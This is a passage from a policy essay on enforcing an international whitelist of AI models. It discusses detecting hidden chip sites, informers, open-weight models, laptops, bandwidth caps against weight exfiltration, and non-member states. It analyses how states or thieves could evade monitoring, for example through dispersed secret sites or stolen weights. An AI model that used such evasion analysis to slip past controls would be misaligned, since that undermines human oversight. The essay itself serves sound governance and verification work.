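Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has located contain only 15% of the world's chips, though it looked just for the largest facilities. Satellite images can reveal big sites by their distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. They base the figure on one study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the figure also depends on nobody trying to hide. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

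Smaller sites are each harder to detect, but a state would need more of them. Hiding 300,000 chips in groups of 10,000 would take 30 secret sites, each with its own staff and suppliers. If each site independently had a 10% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of all 30 staying secret for that year would be only about 4%.

Informers could therefore matter more than satellites. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informers and their families. He has less evidence that surprise inspections work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand one at any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

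A useful research project might need only one small site. Peter Barnett found that fewer than eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. This corresponded to around 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft. Eight H100s could also hold a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight, so the same chips could run an unlisted model that proposed the experiments.

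However, Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and research finding that the benefits of several of the most important advances depend on scale. A team with eight chips could produce many promising ideas without knowing which would work at a larger scale. Testing them at that scale would take a larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

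### Open-weight models

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without relying on a server that the developer could switch off, and nobody has a complete record of who downloaded it. If a government ordered everyone to delete the model, it couldn't confirm that they had, and one surviving copy would be enough to make millions more. A whitelist can't remove these copies, but it can keep them from running on monitored chips.

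According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would leave existing open-weight models alone. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new ones, but nobody would search private computers.

The main argument for the ban is that a developer can't keep safeguards on a model after releasing its weights. When the US government objected to Claude Fable, Anthropic could suspend it and add a filter. If Fable had been an open-weight model, users could have kept the old version. In July 2026, the blogger expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends continued.

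He also thinks the ban might be a smaller loss than it seems. Training a recent open-weight model costs more than $100 million. If that rose to $10 billion by 2030, companies might stop giving the models away even without a ban. Most of these models are Chinese, so he expects an American ban on serving them would achieve little, while a Chinese ban on producing them would work.

Opponents can reply that this is why open weights matter. If a few governments and companies control every strong model, people have no alternative when a model refuses to discuss something its owner dislikes. Plan A's duty to publish research would help a company with a large data centre, but not a university or small business that could afford only to run a model that someone else had trained. The industry is also likely to resist a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions a recent Nvidia-led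 letter supporting open-weight models.

The planners' critics could also make an argument from verification. Open-weight models are the easiest to whitelist because anyone can compute their hashes, testers from any country can examine them, and auditors can replay their answers without endangering a trade secret. Only the users' conversations would need protection. The parties might therefore start their whitelist with existing open-weight models, since keeping those off monitored chips would do little to stop a serious cheat from using them elsewhere.

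A ban on new models would be more valuable, especially if the parties were worried about small groups of criminals. But it would do nothing about a government that trained a model in secret, and it would leave the public more dependent on whoever controlled the list. The case for a ban is strongest for models that have shown a specific, serious danger in tests, and much weaker if the ban covers every model trained after a fixed date.

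### Laptops and stolen weights

Plan A doesn't regulate phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary computers contain nothing comparable. Training a model on many weaker machines connected together is very inefficient. The planners estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

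If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach twice its current level, the planners would tax or cap it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

These precautions are mostly about training. Running a model is much easier, because one laptop can do it without connecting to any others. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 GB at four bits per weight, which fits in the memory of many laptops. To enforce a whitelist on laptops and similar devices, governments would have to put locks in billions of them and stop people from using the unlocked ones they already own. That would be far more intrusive than monitoring data centres. The parties should instead assume that any published model small enough for a laptop is available to everyone, and judge the benefits of excluding a candidate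 from the whitelist with that in mind.

If a thief copied the weights of a closed model that the treaty body had rejected, the whitelist would keep the copy off monitored chips, but the thief could run it on other chips or publish it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies and other government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

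In Plan A, the network connections of the most sensitive data centres are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. A limit of about 13 kilobits per second would make a 1 TB file take 20 years to send. If that limit covered all outgoing traffic, the site could produce only about 750 tokens per second, enough for perhaps 15 users. That would be fine for some research but not for a public chatbot. A busy site would need to allow much more traffic and rely on replay to confirm that the answers contained no hidden weights.

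### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But some of their data centres are in other countries, whose governments might not want to admit foreign inspectors.

A country outside the treaty could run any model on its chips and sell access over the internet. The parties could block its services, and Astral Codex Ten argues that foreign companies generally obey when the United States tells them not to serve Americans. People can get around such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, but most won't bother. The block wouldn't apply to a foreign government or criminal group.

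Controlling the supply of new chips would put more pressure on such countries. Plan A offers late joiners access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth AI creates. The MIRI draft would restrict exports to countries that stay out and limit their use of cloud computing. Without new chips, an outsider's share of the world's computing power would shrink as long as the parties kept adding to their own. If the treaty also halted chip production, that share would shrink much more slowly, if at all.

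The November export rule shows what this pressure could look like. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Getting a government to require such disclosure is easier than getting it to accept a list of models it had no vote on, but the same threats could be used for both.

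### When some unlisted use continues

The remaining unlisted use matters more when a few copies of a model are enough to do harm. A whitelist that covers 98.5% of chips gives little protection against a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, because one copy is enough once the weights are circulating. The whitelist helps much more if the danger comes from millions of copies doing AI research, since it removes 98.5% of the computing power they could use. A state with 300,000 hidden chips could still run a very big research project, but with only about 1.5% of the world's present computing power.

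A whitelist also makes it harder to profit from a forbidden model. A company couldn't serve one to the public from monitored data centres, so it would have less reason to spend billions of dollars training it. That should discourage businesses much more than governments, which might want the model for its military value.

The protection would weaken as training became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year, then in less than four years a developer with 1.5% of today's chips could train a model that would now take all of them. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If that slowed efficiency gains to a tenth of their present rate, the same change would take 38 years. But Scher's guess about how people would respond is informal, and AI agents on hidden chips could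 do some of the research instead.

A covert project can stay behind for a long time if the list keeps growing, as under Plan A, because the listed models keep improving. With a nearly fixed list, as under the MIRI draft, it could eventually overtake the best listed models. If the parties want a fixed list to last for decades, they therefore need much better detection of hidden chips or an agreement that restricts research effectively.

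Even an incomplete list would make some violations easier to prove. If inspectors found an unlisted model at a site with no exemption, they would only need to establish which model it was and that the chips had run it. They wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or what its owner intended to do with it.
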